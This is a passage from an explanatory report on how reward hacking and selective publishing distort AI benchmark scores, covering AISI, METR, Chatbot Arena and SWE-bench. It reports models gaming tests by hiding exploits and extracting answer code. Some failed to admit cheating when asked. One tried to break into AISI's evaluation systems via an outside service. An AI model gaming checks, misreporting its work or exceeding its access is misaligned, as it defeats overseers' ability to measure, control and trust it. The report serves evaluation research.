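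If the runs were independent, the gap between the highest and lowest rates would be about three standard errors, which is unlikely to occur by chance. The three OpenAI models ranged only from 11.4% to 14.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Repeated runs on the same task are not fully independent, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

The models did not reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked them about it afterwards, and they called their actions wrong less than half the time. Some described a forbidden action as allowed, which may have been a misunderstanding. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, so evaluators can't rely on the models' answers or reasoning to count how often they cheat.

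In the most extreme case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. This behavior had little to do with the number of scored tasks. As in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, no honest solution could earn the reward.

### When a score depends on a few long tasks

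METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. This time horizon is different from the horizon of a reward. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

METR (2026) obtained three very different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted cheating. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same basic software for running agents. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

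The last column of the table below shows how much depends on a few long tasks. It uses a simple curve on which a model with a horizon of h hours solves a task of t hours with probability

h/(h + t).

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Expected successes on five 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 2.1 |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 4.1 |
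| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given | at least 4.7 |

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or longer. On this curve, the difference between 71 and 270 hours is less than one additional success on five such tasks. METR's calculation also uses the shorter tasks and estimates how steep the curve is, so its results don't depend on five tasks alone. But as a model comes close to solving every short task, those tasks provide less information about where its success rate falls to 50%.

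Each of the three ways of counting a cheat can bias the estimate. Counting it as a failure underestimates a model that could also have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives credit for a skill the task was not meant to measure. Leaving it out changes which cases count. If a model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve, this removes likely failures and raises the estimate. For Sol, leaving out cheats also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

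METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. A larger set of long tasks would narrow the confidence intervals, but METR would still have to decide how to count cheating. Tasks that leave less room for cheating would help with both problems.

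### Publishing the best of many versions

Developers can also improve a score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site uses these votes to rate the models. The paper found that the site let a few developers test versions privately and withhold results they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

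Part of the benefit of choosing the highest-rated of many versions is luck, as in the optimizer's curse. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model rated 100 points above its opponent wins about 64% of the votes between them. After 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 8 points, so the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions will appear, on average, about 16 points better than it is.

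LMArena, which runs the site, disputes several of the study's claims. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it argues that this bias disappears quickly because users keep voting. If the site combines old and new votes, 2,000 new votes would cut the 16-point overstatement to 8, and more would reduce it further. LMArena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark a score as provisional until the score had 2,000 new votes. If a developer tested only ten equally good versions, the winner's score would be overstated by about 12 points but would not be marked as provisional.

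New votes remove only the part of the gain that came from luck. If the versions' true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner of 27 will score about 43 points above the average version, and 37 of those points will remain however many people vote. Users of the site do prefer that version, but this may reflect a style that suits the site more than an ability to do other work. The programmer Simon Willison criticised the organisers for not addressing the incentive to submit dozens of versions and publish only the best.

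Singh and colleagues also tested how much a model gains from training on data from the site. When they raised the share of such data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test with similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model may have learned something useful from the prompts, which come from real users, so the gain does not prove gaming. But it favors developers whose models appear more often on the site. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with publicly available weights received less than a third in total.

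Some of the researchers had an interest in the result, since several work at Cohere, which had submitted models to the site and complained that users saw one of them too rarely. The researchers want the site to publish every result and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. With three equal versions, the overstatement after 2,000 votes would be about 7 points. Publishing every result would also let readers correct for the selection.

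### Tests that reject correct work

A benchmark can also make a model look worse than it is. In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair real past faults in open-source software, and tests check each repair. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that models often failed. According to *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

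That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. The rate among the remaining problems is probably lower, because OpenAI chose the ones that models tended to fail. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro in 2026 and again found many tests that reject correct solutions.

These are false negatives, whereas having only a few easy tests causes false positives. Adding tests can create more false negatives, which also favor agents that look up the answer. If the tests for 82 problems accept only the original repair, an agent that writes its own correct repair for every problem scores 84%, while one that copies all the original repairs scores 100%. NIST found agents looking up code on this benchmark too. A developer who trained on such tasks would reward copying over solving the problem, even if the tests covered every possible input.

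### Why the cause is hard to establish

No report on a released model can compare it with an otherwise identical model that was trained on more cases or over a longer period. Comparing different models doesn't isolate the effect of either, because the models also differ in size, data and training methods. Even the relation between ability and hacking is unclear. Cursor found that more capable models hacked more, except among OpenAI's models, while Zhao and colleagues found that more capable models hacked less. AISI found no clear trend and suspects that the details of training matter more than ability alone.

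Published cases are also a poor guide to how common hacking is. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) treats METR's examples as evidence about particular tasks and test software, not as estimates for frontier models in general. People are more likely to write about a striking hack than about ordinary attempts, and a hack that nobody notices counts as a success.

Developers also control much of the information. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report on Sol, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could remove confidential details and withdraw without anyone being told. METR also acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims, partly to maintain good relations with the companies, and says it considered those claims neither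 solidly defensible nor very relevant.

A developer with full access can sometimes find the cause of a strange behaviour. Rogero describes how several of OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and similar creatures unusually often. OpenAI traced this to a reward model that was meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality and gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI had then used some of those answers to train later models, which strengthened the habit. The reward model was consistently biased towards these answers, so using it to score more answers would not have removed the bias.

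Outsiders would need similar access to reach such conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR's recommendations after the Hugging Face incident include letting them run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the resulting model changes. To test the effect of a small scoring sample, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a fixed set of tests and one with new tests for every attempt, and compare how often each copy hacks.
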